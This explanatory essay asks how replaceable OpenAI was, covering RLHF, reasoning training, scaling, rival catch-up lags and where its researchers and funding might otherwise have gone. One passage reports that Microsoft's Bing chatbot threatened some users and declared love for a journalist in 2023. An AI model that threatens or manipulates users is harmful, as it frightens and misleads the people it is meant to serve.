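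OpenAI did most of the work of applying human-feedback training to language. In mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT-1, tried a prototype with an older kind of network, but it did not look good enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team, which finished its first project in September 2019 using a version of GPT-2. The resulting models summarized articles mostly by copying sentences from them. A year later, the team had a model that summarized Reddit posts, and people preferred its summaries to the ones the posters had written.

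Also in September 2019, Florian Böhm and colleagues at universities in Germany, Britain and Israel collected ratings of 2,500 summaries, trained a network to predict them, and used that network to train a summarizer by reinforcement learning. People rated its summaries above those of standard systems. The group could have read the 2017 paper, so its work is not fully independent, but it did not rely on OpenAI's language models.

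In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to carry out all kinds of written requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's attempts. In tests, the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

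The small model was better at answering what people had asked, though it did not know more than the large one. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI-testing organization METR, suspects that the comparison made InstructGPT look better than it was because it had learned from the judges' preferences, according to a footnote in *What just happened?*. But when OpenAI repeated the test with contractors who had supplied no training data, their preferences were similar. Even if the effect was somewhat smaller than it looked, a cheap extra stage of training had made as much difference to users as a hundredfold increase in size.

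### Was RLHF bound to come?

Some people who worry about AI accuse Christiano of speeding it up, because RLHF turned language models into a product. Christiano has replied that RLHF was inevitable. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI whose team built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3. Christiano thinks Schulman would have used RLHF, or something just as good, without help from the safety researchers.

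Christiano also thinks that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. In his view, people were impressed because it was free and easy to talk to, and because most of them had not noticed how much language models had improved. He saw only modest differences between two models that OpenAI offered in 2022, one trained to imitate answers that people rated highly and the other trained by reinforcement learning.

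Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagrees with him on both points. He regards RLHF as almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. It is hard to write example conversations that cover everything a chatbot should avoid saying, and embarrassing remarks had been the main problem with earlier chatbots. By Habryka's count, Anthropic was the only other leading laboratory to set up RLHF in the more than two years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He gives little weight to Anthropic because many of the same people worked there, or to Schulman because he was himself partly motivated by safety.

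Habryka's count leaves out DeepMind's Sparrow, but Irving led that project, so including it does little to support Christiano's argument. In all three laboratories, people who had worked at OpenAI were central to applying RLHF to large language models. Ngo, who sides with Habryka, adds that the people most likely to have done the work in Christiano's place were also safety researchers, who were also telling themselves that somebody else would do it anyway.

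The evidence on whether imitation would have been enough is mixed. In OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, people preferred a model trained on example answers over GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, and they preferred a model with RLHF over both. So imitation helped, and RLHF improved on it. Ngo cites the 1.3-billion-parameter model's win over a much larger one, and describes the larger model as a version of GPT-3 that had already learned from examples. But OpenAI's headline result was a comparison with ordinary GPT-3, which had not been trained on the example answers, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF and how much from the examples.

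Ngo and Habryka also both cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users and declared its love for a journalist in February 2023. Ngo says it had no RLHF, and concludes that RLHF was important for making ChatGPT pleasant to use. Habryka made the same argument, but he relied on an outsider's guess about Microsoft's methods. Microsoft may instead have trained its chatbot badly. Another participant in the discussion replied that the chatbot also repeated itself a lot, which Google's LaMDA did not do, even though LaMDA had no reinforcement learning either.

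Habryka and Christiano were mostly arguing about what would have happened if OpenAI had existed without a safety team working on RLHF. If nobody had founded OpenAI, Schulman would have had no team there to do that work instead. LaMDA is better evidence of what would have happened in that case. When Google described LaMDA, in the same month that OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it had already trained the model partly on people's judgements of its replies. Google also owned DeepMind, which had some of the world's best specialists in reinforcement learning. Google would very likely have combined human judgements with their methods once it wanted to release a chatbot. Its first product might have been less obedient and more embarrassing than ChatGPT, which could have made its managers hesitate for longer.

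RLHF may have sped up AI more through its effect on OpenAI's own plans. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for people to have a meaningful conversation with it about human values and give it feedback (Hao is quoted in *What just happened?*). Ngo says that Amodei justified GPT-2 and GPT-3 largely by arguing that larger models would help safety research. As Ngo understands it, Irving supported this plan and Christiano opposed it. DeepMind's work on virtual characters gave nobody a similar reason to build a giant language model.

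### Reasoning training

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so it has trouble with problems that take many steps. It may get 17 × 24 wrong if it answers immediately. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add the two results. Writing out the steps gives the model more computation and somewhere to keep its intermediate results. Reasoning training has the model write out steps and rewards the attempts that succeed.

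DeepMind had an early version of one part of reasoning training in 2017. Wang Ling and colleagues there collected about 100,000 algebra problems with explanations in ordinary language, and trained a network to write an explanation before choosing an answer. This was before GPT-1, and OpenAI had published nothing similar. The network was too weak to solve many of the problems.

Google's researchers took up the idea again once they had large language models. In November 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". The models wrote down each digit and carry when adding long numbers, and tracked every variable line by line when working out what a short computer program would do. They did much better at both tasks as a result. Two months later Jason Wei and colleagues at Google Brain showed that a sufficiently large model needed no extra training.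 They put eight worked examples in the prompt, with the reasoning written out, and the model imitated them. This chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%.

OpenAI contributed less to the idea in these papers than to the conditions that made it work. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and Google modeled PaLM on GPT-3. OpenAI had also written the mathematics problems the papers used. The research in turn influenced OpenAI through Wei, who later joined the company and worked on o1.

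Publication dates probably understate how many people had the idea of chain-of-thought prompting. Some users of GPT-3 noticed in 2020 that it did better at arithmetic when they made it explain itself. Ngo says that Janus, a pseudonymous independent researcher, knew about the technique more than a year before it became widely known and did not publicize it because she was worried about speeding up AI. The idea seems to have been easy to find for anyone with access to a model of GPT-3's size, and at first only OpenAI offered such access.

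In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method for training a model on its own reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and answers a question. If the answer is right, the reasoning goes into a new training set. If it is wrong, the researchers give the model the correct answer and ask it to write reasoning that leads there. They then train the model on everything it got right and repeat the process with the improved version. DeepMind had trained AlphaZero on its own games in much the same way. With STaR, a 6-billion-parameter model did about as well on common-sense questions as a version of GPT-3 almost 30 times as large. The smaller model came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had set out to reproduce GPT-3, so this work also depended on OpenAI.

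A method that rewards only right answers can also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach them. Process supervision deals with this by having people judge each step. In November 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, including Irving, compared feedback on each step with feedback on final answers. Both led to about the same number of correct answers, but judging the steps helped prevent faulty reasoning. In May 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published a much larger study, with 800,000 judgements of individual steps. They found that a network trained on these judgements was better at picking out correct solutions to hard mathematics problems than one trained only on final answers.

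By 2024 several laboratories were applying reinforcement learning to mathematics. In February the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to improve a small model's score on competition problems from 47% to 52%. In July DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which combined a language model with the methods of AlphaZero and learned by trying to prove millions of statements in a language that a computer can check. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

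OpenAI released o1 that September. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, it solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's best earlier model. Unlike AlphaProof, which could only write formal proofs, o1 could answer ordinary questions in ordinary language. OpenAI also published curves showing that o1's results improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. This gave companies another use for computation, and other companies soon released their own reasoning models.

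Reasoning training looks like the method that others could most easily have developed without OpenAI. Google had published most of the ingredients, and DeepMind had more experience than anyone with programs that improve by practising. But reasoning training needs a strong language model to start from, so if large models had arrived several years late, chain-of-thought prompting and its successors would have been late too, though perhaps by less. DeepMind's leaders had always expected to reach AGI through reinforcement learning, and might have applied it to a language model as soon as they had a good one.

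### Who was willing to pay

All three methods had several sources, but very few organizations were ready to spend heavily on them. Scaling laws are the clearest example. Baidu published its curves in December 2017, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft could all read them. OpenAI had much less money than any of these companies, but it was the first to use such curves to justify a model as large as GPT-3. Ngo says that Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-3's training to 10,000 graphics processors. The university researchers who had found almost the same formula could not have trained a model at that scale.

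RLHF needed much less money. A company that already had a large language model only had to pay for some contractors and a little extra computation. It mainly needed a few people who believed the method would work on language and were willing to continue through several years of poor results. OpenAI had such people, and lost some of them to DeepMind and Anthropic. By 2024, neither money nor belief was comparably scarce for reasoning training, because ChatGPT had brought in investment and many companies were looking for the next way to improve their models.

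Hao goes further, arguing that only OpenAI could have produced the giant models and the race to build them, because of its billionaire founders, its unusual beliefs and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks she underestimates Moore's law, the tendency of chips to become cheaper and more powerful over time. Lambda, a company that rents out chips, estimated in 2020 that training GPT-3 would cost at least $4.6 million at its prices. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same training run would cost about $140,000 ten years later, which even a university group could afford. Falling prices therefore limit how long a model like GPT-3 could have been delayed, but the delay could still have been several years.

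## How long rivals took to match OpenAI's models

Once OpenAI had announced a model, any company with enough chips could try to match it. The time lags between OpenAI's models and its rivals' are the firmest figures available on how replaceable OpenAI was, though the rivals had seen its results. The lags below are measured in months from OpenAI's announcement to the rival's, or to the end of training for Gopher.

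| OpenAI's model | Rival | Rival's date | Months later | How similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind) | Trained by December 2020, announced December 2021 | 7 (18 to announcement) | Dense, 280 billion parameters, better on most shared tests |
| GPT-3 | PanGu-α (Huawei and partners) | April 2021 | 11 | Dense, 207 billion parameters, but undertrained |
| GPT-3 | HyperCLOVA (Naver) | May 2021 | 12 | Dense, 204 billion parameters, but published tests stop at 82 billion |
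| GPT-3 | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | August 2021 | 14 | Dense, 178 billion parameters, mainly English |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Claude (Anthropic) | March 2023 | 3½ | Users preferred its answers in blind comparisons |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 9 | Slightly ahead or behind, depending on the method of testing |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 12 | Level or ahead |
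| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) and Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2025 | 4 | About equal in mathematics and programming |

### The models that followed GPT-3

DeepMind was the first to match GPT-3, when it finished training Gopher in December 2020. According to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Gopher was larger, so training it took about 1.6 times as much computation. It beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks with comparable results. By the time DeepMind finally announced Gopher, Fortune could list larger systems from Microsoft and Nvidia, from Google and from Alibaba, so Gopher looked late.

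OpenAI also delayed publishing GPT-3. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies, estimates that the GPT-3 paper came out about four months later than it could have. OpenAI may have finished training the model as early as October 2019. If so, DeepMind finished training its rival model about 14 months after OpenAI did, but it had no published GPT-3 to copy for the first half of that time.

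The Chinese and Korean models were openly modelled on GPT-3, and neither clearly equalled it. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) built PanGu-α because they wanted a Chinese counterpart to GPT-3, which had learned mostly from English and which few people could use. They began training the largest version on 2,048 Huawei chips, but moved half of them to other experiments partway through. They tested only the 2.6-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions on learning from examples in the prompt, and acknowledged that all their models were undertrained. By one outside estimate, the largest used about a sixth as much computation as GPT-3.

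Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced HyperCLOVA a month later. Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text, which gave Naver a reason to build its own model. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports results for models of up to 82 billion parameters that copied GPT-3's design, but none for the 204-billion-parameter version Naver had announced.

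Jurassic-1 was therefore the first publicly announced model close to GPT-3 in size, design and language. AI21 Labs, the Israeli start-up that built it, had raised only about $35 million. Google had far more money and chips, yet it did not announce a dense model larger than GPT-3 until PaLM, 22 months after GPT-3. How soon a company caught up depended more on how much it wanted such a model than on what it could afford.

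Meta, Facebook's parent company, took two years to publish OPT-175B, a deliberate replica of GPT-3. Rethink Priorities found that it scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and estimated that its final training run cost about a seventh as much, largely because of better chips.

In August 2020, 86 days after the GPT-3 paper, Branwen noted that nobody had since announced a dense model even as large as Microsoft's earlier 17-billion-parameter one. Branwen was replying to someone who argued that Nvidia and Microsoft had built their largest models almost incidentally, so other companies would reach GPT-3's scale one paper at a time, at most a handful of years later. Branwen answered that a handful of years matters a great deal if AGI may be only a decade or so away, and that companies often fail to pursue obvious opportunities for years.

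Eighty-six days is a short time to plan, train and write up a giant model, so rivals could have been working on one without having announced it. DeepMind spent several months of 2020 collecting text for Gopher without telling the public. But the lack of announcements is evidence against the idea that another laboratory was about to publish its own GPT-3. Such a laboratory would have had good reason to announce its model quickly, and none did for eleven months.

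### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1

Anthropic released Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT came out. That spring, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, preferred Claude's answers to those of the model behind ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained an early Claude by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but decided not to release it, so most of the lag was the time it took to change its mind. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which also makes Claude weak evidence of how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI. Google's Bard, whose underlying model was also older than ChatGPT, came out a week after Claude and was less capable.

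GPT-4 took longer to match. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with a score of 90.0% on a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. However, Gemini had worked through each question up to 32 times and given the most common answer when enough of the attempts agreed. When both models answered directly after seeing five examples, Gemini scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% under those conditions in March 2024, and later that month it took first place on Chatbot Arena from a newer version of GPT-4. About 12 months is therefore a safer estimate of the lag than the nine months to Gemini Ultra's announcement.

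Companies had far more money and motivation to catch up in 2023 than in 2020, yet GPT-4 kept its lead for longer than GPT-3 had. One likely reason is that OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training text or methods, whereas it had described GPT-3's design in detail. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before announcing it, which gave the company a long head start on the model's successors.

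OpenAI was secretive about o1 as well, but rivals matched it in four months. DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model after ten weeks, then released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day that Moonshot AI presented Kimi k1.5. On the qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems and Kimi k1.5 solved 77.5%. OpenAI had reported 74% for o1 in September, and the December version of o1 solved 79.2%. On graduate-level science questions, o1 still scored about four points higher than R1.

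The short lag has two good explanations. DeepSeek was using reinforcement learning on mathematics seven months before o1 came out, and reasoning training was cheap at this stage for a company that already had a strong language model. DeepSeek later said that turning its existing model into R1 cost about $294,000.

### From a lag to an arrival time

Between seeing a result and matching it, a company has to notice that the result matters, decide to pay for its own version, and build it. Training takes up little of this time. Kim and colleagues trained their 82-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens in 13.4 days, and DeepMind trained Gopher in about 38 days.

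The details in OpenAI's paper did not save its rivals much work. Rethink Priorities estimates that publishing all the technical settings of a model like GPT-3 saves a developer copying it about 8% of the computation. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, the training text and the chips. Rethink Priorities thinks they had not realized how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved as they were made larger.

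A copying lag usually understates how long a rival would have taken unaided. Without GPT-3 as an example, rivals' researchers would have had to persuade managers to spend millions of dollars on a guess. The start of the lag is also uncertain, because some copiers may have begun their projects months after the GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that researchers showed remarkably little interest in the paper when it appeared, and that the public noticed only after OpenAI let some people try the model.

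A rival's lag is a fair measure of how much later a result would have come without OpenAI only if the rival was already building the same thing. Such a rival would have finished at about the same time whether or not OpenAI published. Google's LaMDA, announced a year after GPT-3 and descended from an earlier Google chatbot, partly fits this description.

Gopher could support either view. Suppose DeepMind was mainly following OpenAI, and its leaders dismissed large language models until GPT-3 changed their minds. Without GPT-3, if nothing else had changed their minds for another two years, DeepMind would have finished Gopher in December 2022, 31 months after GPT-3 actually appeared instead of seven.

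Now suppose DeepMind was already working toward a large language model. Irving later recalled that the company had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push internally. If that push saved six months of arguing over chips, DeepMind would otherwise have finished Gopher in June 2021, 13 months after GPT-3. The two years and the six months are invented, but they show that the same seven-month lag is compatible with very different answers.

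Irving's recollection supports the shorter delay, but only for a world in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 and kept it secret. If OpenAI had never been founded, Irving could not have brought his confidence in large models from OpenAI to DeepMind, and the longer delay becomes more plausible. Even then, Google Brain might have given DeepMind that confidence in less than two years.

Rethink Priorities gives a shorter estimate of about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This is how much later it thinks another group would have either built a model with GPT-3's abilities or discovered the scaling laws behind it if OpenAI had not published its papers on them. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI existed but didn't publish this work. It is less informative about GPT-3 because either discovery would count, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had published a very similar scaling law before OpenAI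 did. The difficult step was paying for the giant model, which could have taken another group much longer.

DeepSeek's four-month lag is easier to interpret. The company was already working on reasoning training, so without o1 it might have reached R1's level only a few months later than it did. But the lag doesn't show whether anyone would have founded DeepSeek, or when it would have had a strong language model to train, if GPT-3 and ChatGPT had never appeared.

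### The leading laboratories in late 2026

By late 2026 OpenAI was one of several companies with models of about the same ability. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the 23 October scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into an index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 53 points, the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58.

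Such rankings change quickly. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, which the public cannot download. Six weeks earlier, Kimi had been three points behind.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of closed models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, used its own index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

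These lags are shorter than they used to be. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open-weight models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, 16 months after its release. DeepSeek then took seven months to match GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. But the measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

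Such narrow gaps are weak evidence that somebody else would have built GPT-3 at about the same time, because a company can be three months behind on a project that everyone is pursuing and still have needed years to decide on its own that the project was worthwhile. The companies of 2026 all train large models to predict text and then improve them with reinforcement learning, and their investors expect them to. They can read one another's papers, hire one another's staff, study the models that others release, and train on the answers of a rival's chatbot. In 2019, Google had many more chips than OpenAI but was not trying to build a GPT-3.

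The time rivals took to match OpenAI's models is better evidence about what would happen if OpenAI disappeared now than about what would have happened if it had never existed. Anthropic and Google already have models about as good as OpenAI's, and Moonshot AI is only months behind. If OpenAI had closed in December 2026, these companies would still have had the methods, the customers and a reason to keep going, and some of them would probably have hired its researchers.

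## Where OpenAI's researchers would have worked

Without OpenAI, the people who built its language models would have worked elsewhere, and several had excellent offers. Only a few people did the most important work. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo describes GPT-1 as mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, and says Dario Amodei pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Jared Kaplan led the study of scaling laws, John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman recruited much of the early staff.

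The last column of the table is a judgement.

| Person | Before OpenAI | Known offer from elsewhere | Most likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Google Brain | $6 million a year from Google | Google Brain |
| Amodei | Baidu, then Google Brain | None | Google Brain |
| Schulman | Doctoral student at Berkeley | $250,000 a year from DeepMind | DeepMind |
| Radford | Indico, a start-up he co-founded | None | Google Brain or Facebook |
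| Brockman | Stripe, a payments company | None | Another start-up |
| Kaplan | Physics professor at Johns Hopkins | None | Physics |

### The offers they turned down

Sutskever's alternative to OpenAI is the clearest, because he already worked at Google. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, he turned down $6 million a year from the company to join OpenAI. He took a long time to decide. On the day of the launch, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Altman answered, a little over an hour before the announcement was due, that Sutskever had just given his word.

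Amodei was a senior research scientist at Google Brain before he moved to OpenAI in 2016, so he could have stayed there. Schulman was finishing his doctorate. Brockman wrote in a February 2016 email, included in *OpenAI Email Archives*, that DeepMind had offered Schulman $250,000 a year and that Schulman thought he could easily get $300,000. OpenAI had first offered its founding researchers $175,000 each. The day after the launch it added $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Another founder, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

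These sums probably overstate how hard Google and Facebook would have competed for the same people without OpenAI, because some of the offers were attempts to stop them from joining OpenAI. Google would not have needed to pay Sutskever $6 million if nobody had been trying to hire him away.

The other three are harder to place. Radford had no doctorate, but in 2015 he published a well-known method for generating images with Luke Metz, a colleague at Indico, and Soumith Chintala of Facebook. Metz went to Google Brain the next year, and Radford could have gone with him or joined Chintala at Facebook. Brockman left Stripe in 2015 and wanted to work on AI, but he was an engineer and organizer with no research record, so he would more likely have started a company than joined Google Brain. Kaplan was a physicist who only began working with OpenAI in about 2018, when it already had large experiments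 for him to study. Without them he would probably have stayed in physics.

### If Google had kept them

If OpenAI had not existed, Google Brain would have had Sutskever, Amodei and perhaps Radford, as well as Noam Shazeer, who already wanted to train a trillion-parameter model. These researchers would have had far more chips than OpenAI could offer, and their colleagues would have invented the transformer. This is the best argument that large language models could have arrived sooner without OpenAI.

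Google was also good at getting people back. Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman considered the best researcher at Google Brain, earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, according to Brockman's email. Goodfellow joined OpenAI anyway, but returned to Google in early 2017 because most of the people he worked with were there.

But Sutskever may not have believed so strongly in scale when he left Google. In February 2016 he told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that huge clusters of computers "play a less important role". By June 2017 he was telling Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In between, he had watched OpenAI's Dota program improve as it used more computation. He might have changed his mind if he had stayed at Google too, since a month later he also cited recent large experiments by Google and Facebook.

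Lack of authority would have been a bigger problem. As OpenAI's vice president of research, Amodei could direct much of its computation to GPT-3. At Google he would have been one of many senior scientists, and Shazeer's experience suggests that even a famous one could not make the company follow his plan. Sutskever might have had more influence, judging by what Google offered him, but he would still have had to persuade managers to give chips to a model with no particular use instead of a better translation system.

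### If they had scattered

The known offers came from three different laboratories, so the group might never have met. Schulman's case shows what could have been lost. He specialized in reinforcement learning, which DeepMind's leaders considered the way to reach AGI. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used an algorithm Schulman developed at OpenAI to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. If Schulman had gone to DeepMind, he would probably have worked on those simulated bodies himself.

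At OpenAI he had GPT-3 to work with, and by 2021 he was developing WebGPT, a version that could search the internet. Ngo understands that ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code, and a member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Kaplan's contribution also depended on other people's work, since he needed a series of language models to measure and a laboratory willing to act on the result.

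Other people could have supplied most of these pieces. Google had its own pretrained transformers, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had found a similar scaling law. So scattering OpenAI's researchers would have delayed the project mainly if it was hard to bring the pieces and a large budget together.

### If they had started another laboratory

Brockman wanted to build something, Altman wanted a rival to Google, and Musk had money. Investors had already funded at least two start-ups that aimed to build AGI, DeepMind and the Californian company Vicarious. In January 2018, before OpenAI had published any of its GPT models, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that these people were very eager to invest.

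Holden Karnofsky, who joined OpenAI's board in 2017, has also guessed that a similar company would have existed without it. But he had helped to fund OpenAI, which gives him a motive to believe this.

The same people did later start several laboratories. Amodei and Kaplan co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, now runs Thinking Machines Lab, as Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Under Threat of Perjury*. But these founders had become famous through OpenAI, and they raised money from investors who had seen GPT-3 or ChatGPT. In 2016 Brockman would have been a former Stripe executive asking for tens of millions of dollars for research with no foreseeable product.

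A later laboratory might also have chosen the wrong project. Vicarious had rich backers and wanted to build AGI, but it studied ideas from neuroscience and later turned to robots. OpenAI itself spent much of its first three years on games and a robot hand. A company founded in 2018 could have started with the transformer, but it would have needed someone like Radford to see its promise.

Most likely, Sutskever and Amodei would have stayed at Google, Schulman would have gone to DeepMind, and Brockman or Altman would have tried to start something smaller. Google would then have had some of the strongest believers in scaling, but would not have put them in charge.

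### Conviction and cheap computers

How much this would have mattered depends on whether people had to believe in scaling to do it. Gwern Branwen thinks they did. In *Is OpenAI OK?*, written after Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, Branwen argues that OpenAI had far fewer resources than DeepMind, Google Brain or Facebook in 2020 but had "taste". Radford, Sutskever, Kaplan, Amodei and a few others bet heavily on larger models just as they began to work. Branwen asks "Where are they now?" about Baidu's researchers, who had published the first modern paper on scaling laws.

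OpenAI also had less to lose by betting on scaling. It could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, which was to use a large staff to invent the parts of an intelligent machine one by one. If scaling had failed, OpenAI would have remained behind DeepMind, as it would have if it had never tried scaling. Sutskever would not have faced the same choice at Google.

Branwen has suggested a rough formula in which somebody will attempt a project like this once their resources multiplied by their fanaticism reach some threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 100. OpenAI has 10 units of resources and a fanaticism of 12, which makes 120, so it goes ahead. Google has 50 units and a fanaticism of 1, which makes 50, so it does not. If the price of computation halves every two years, Google's money buys twice as much after two years, and it reaches 100 with the same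 fanaticism. If its fanaticism is only 0.1, it needs almost nine years.

Branwen's example of a long wait is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Sutskever helped build as a student in 2012. It started the modern boom in neural networks, and its hardware cost only about $1,000. Many companies could have afforded something similar years earlier, but none tried.

One critic of Branwen expected other companies to reach GPT-3's scale one paper at a time. The critic replied that this would take no special conviction, because a company does not need a theory of intelligence to spend less than $5 million on a better model. The critic also thought AlexNet was a poor comparison, because its inventors had few successes to point to, while neural networks were succeeding everywhere by 2020.

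The cost of GPT-3 supports this reply. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay written soon after the model appeared, estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million in computation and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google was spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, so a GPT-3 would have used less than a thousandth of its annual research budget.

The growth of models before GPT-3 seems to support it too. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and a year later Microsoft had a model with 17 billion. Another year of growth at the same rate would have produced a model with about 190 billion parameters, slightly larger than GPT-3, by February 2021. By this estimate, OpenAI was only nine months ahead of the trend.

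But OpenAI had helped to create the trend. The calculation starts from GPT-2, which the companies that built the larger models had all seen. The low price also only partly supports the critic's case. If GPT-3 would have cost Google so little, something other than money must have held the company back, and a lack of conviction is the obvious possibility.

People's later claims that scaling was obvious are weak evidence. Branwen noticed that within half a year of GPT-3's publication, researchers were saying they had predicted it all along, and a year and a half after that, they were calling it mere engineering. The critic's argument carries more weight because he made it before other companies had caught up. Branwen probably had the better explanation of why OpenAI was first, but the critic was right that conviction matters less as computation gets cheaper.

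### The $30 million grant

OpenAI also needed money to pay its researchers. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, announced that it had recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a board seat for Karnofsky, its executive director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

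Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may have affected Open Philanthropy's judgement. Because of them, some of the people who might have founded a different laboratory already knew a possible funder.

The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. In July 2017, OpenAI had 55 employees. If each cost $300,000 a year, about what it offered new researchers including a normal bonus, its payroll was $16.5 million a year. Sutskever wanted to increase its number of graphics processors from 600 to 5,000, which he thought would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 to $6 million to run for a year. Each yearly grant payment of $10 million would have covered less than a third of that year's combined payroll and processor costs.

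Open Philanthropy's money also came at a useful time. Elon Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter until he stopped during the 2017 negotiations, according to an OpenAI lawyer quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Open Philanthropy's payments replaced half of that quarterly amount. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) puts Musk's donations at $38 million in all.

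In an online exchange years later, a defender of the grant who had reread the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". The defender was right about the founding, which came more than a year before the grant. The defender also claimed that with less money OpenAI would have created its for-profit company sooner, so the grant might have slowed OpenAI down. By this account, Altman had not been desperate and had treated the grant as a friendly invitation to join.

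A critic answered that OpenAI might have run out of money before it had a result impressive enough to attract Microsoft. The critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million per draw, each with a 1% chance of winning. With $30 million, a laboratory has a 26% chance of drawing at least one winner. For a laboratory that already has $100 million, another $30 million raises the chance from 63% to 73%. The grant therefore mattered more if OpenAI had few other donors.

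The defender thought the urn was a bad analogy. To survive, OpenAI needed only a result good enough to raise another $30 million on some terms, not one worth $1 billion. The defender had sat on the board of Vicarious and seen investors support it because they liked its story and smaller achievements. OpenAI's founders had also pledged up to $1 billion.

The pledges were less secure than this suggests, since Musk stopped paying his. But OpenAI had other possible sources of money. In September 2017 Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations, according to notes that Shivon Zilis sent to Musk. Altman also mentioned that Karnofsky disliked the idea of a for-profit and might give much more, possibly $100 million, if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. In February 2018 OpenAI said it was broadening its base of funders.

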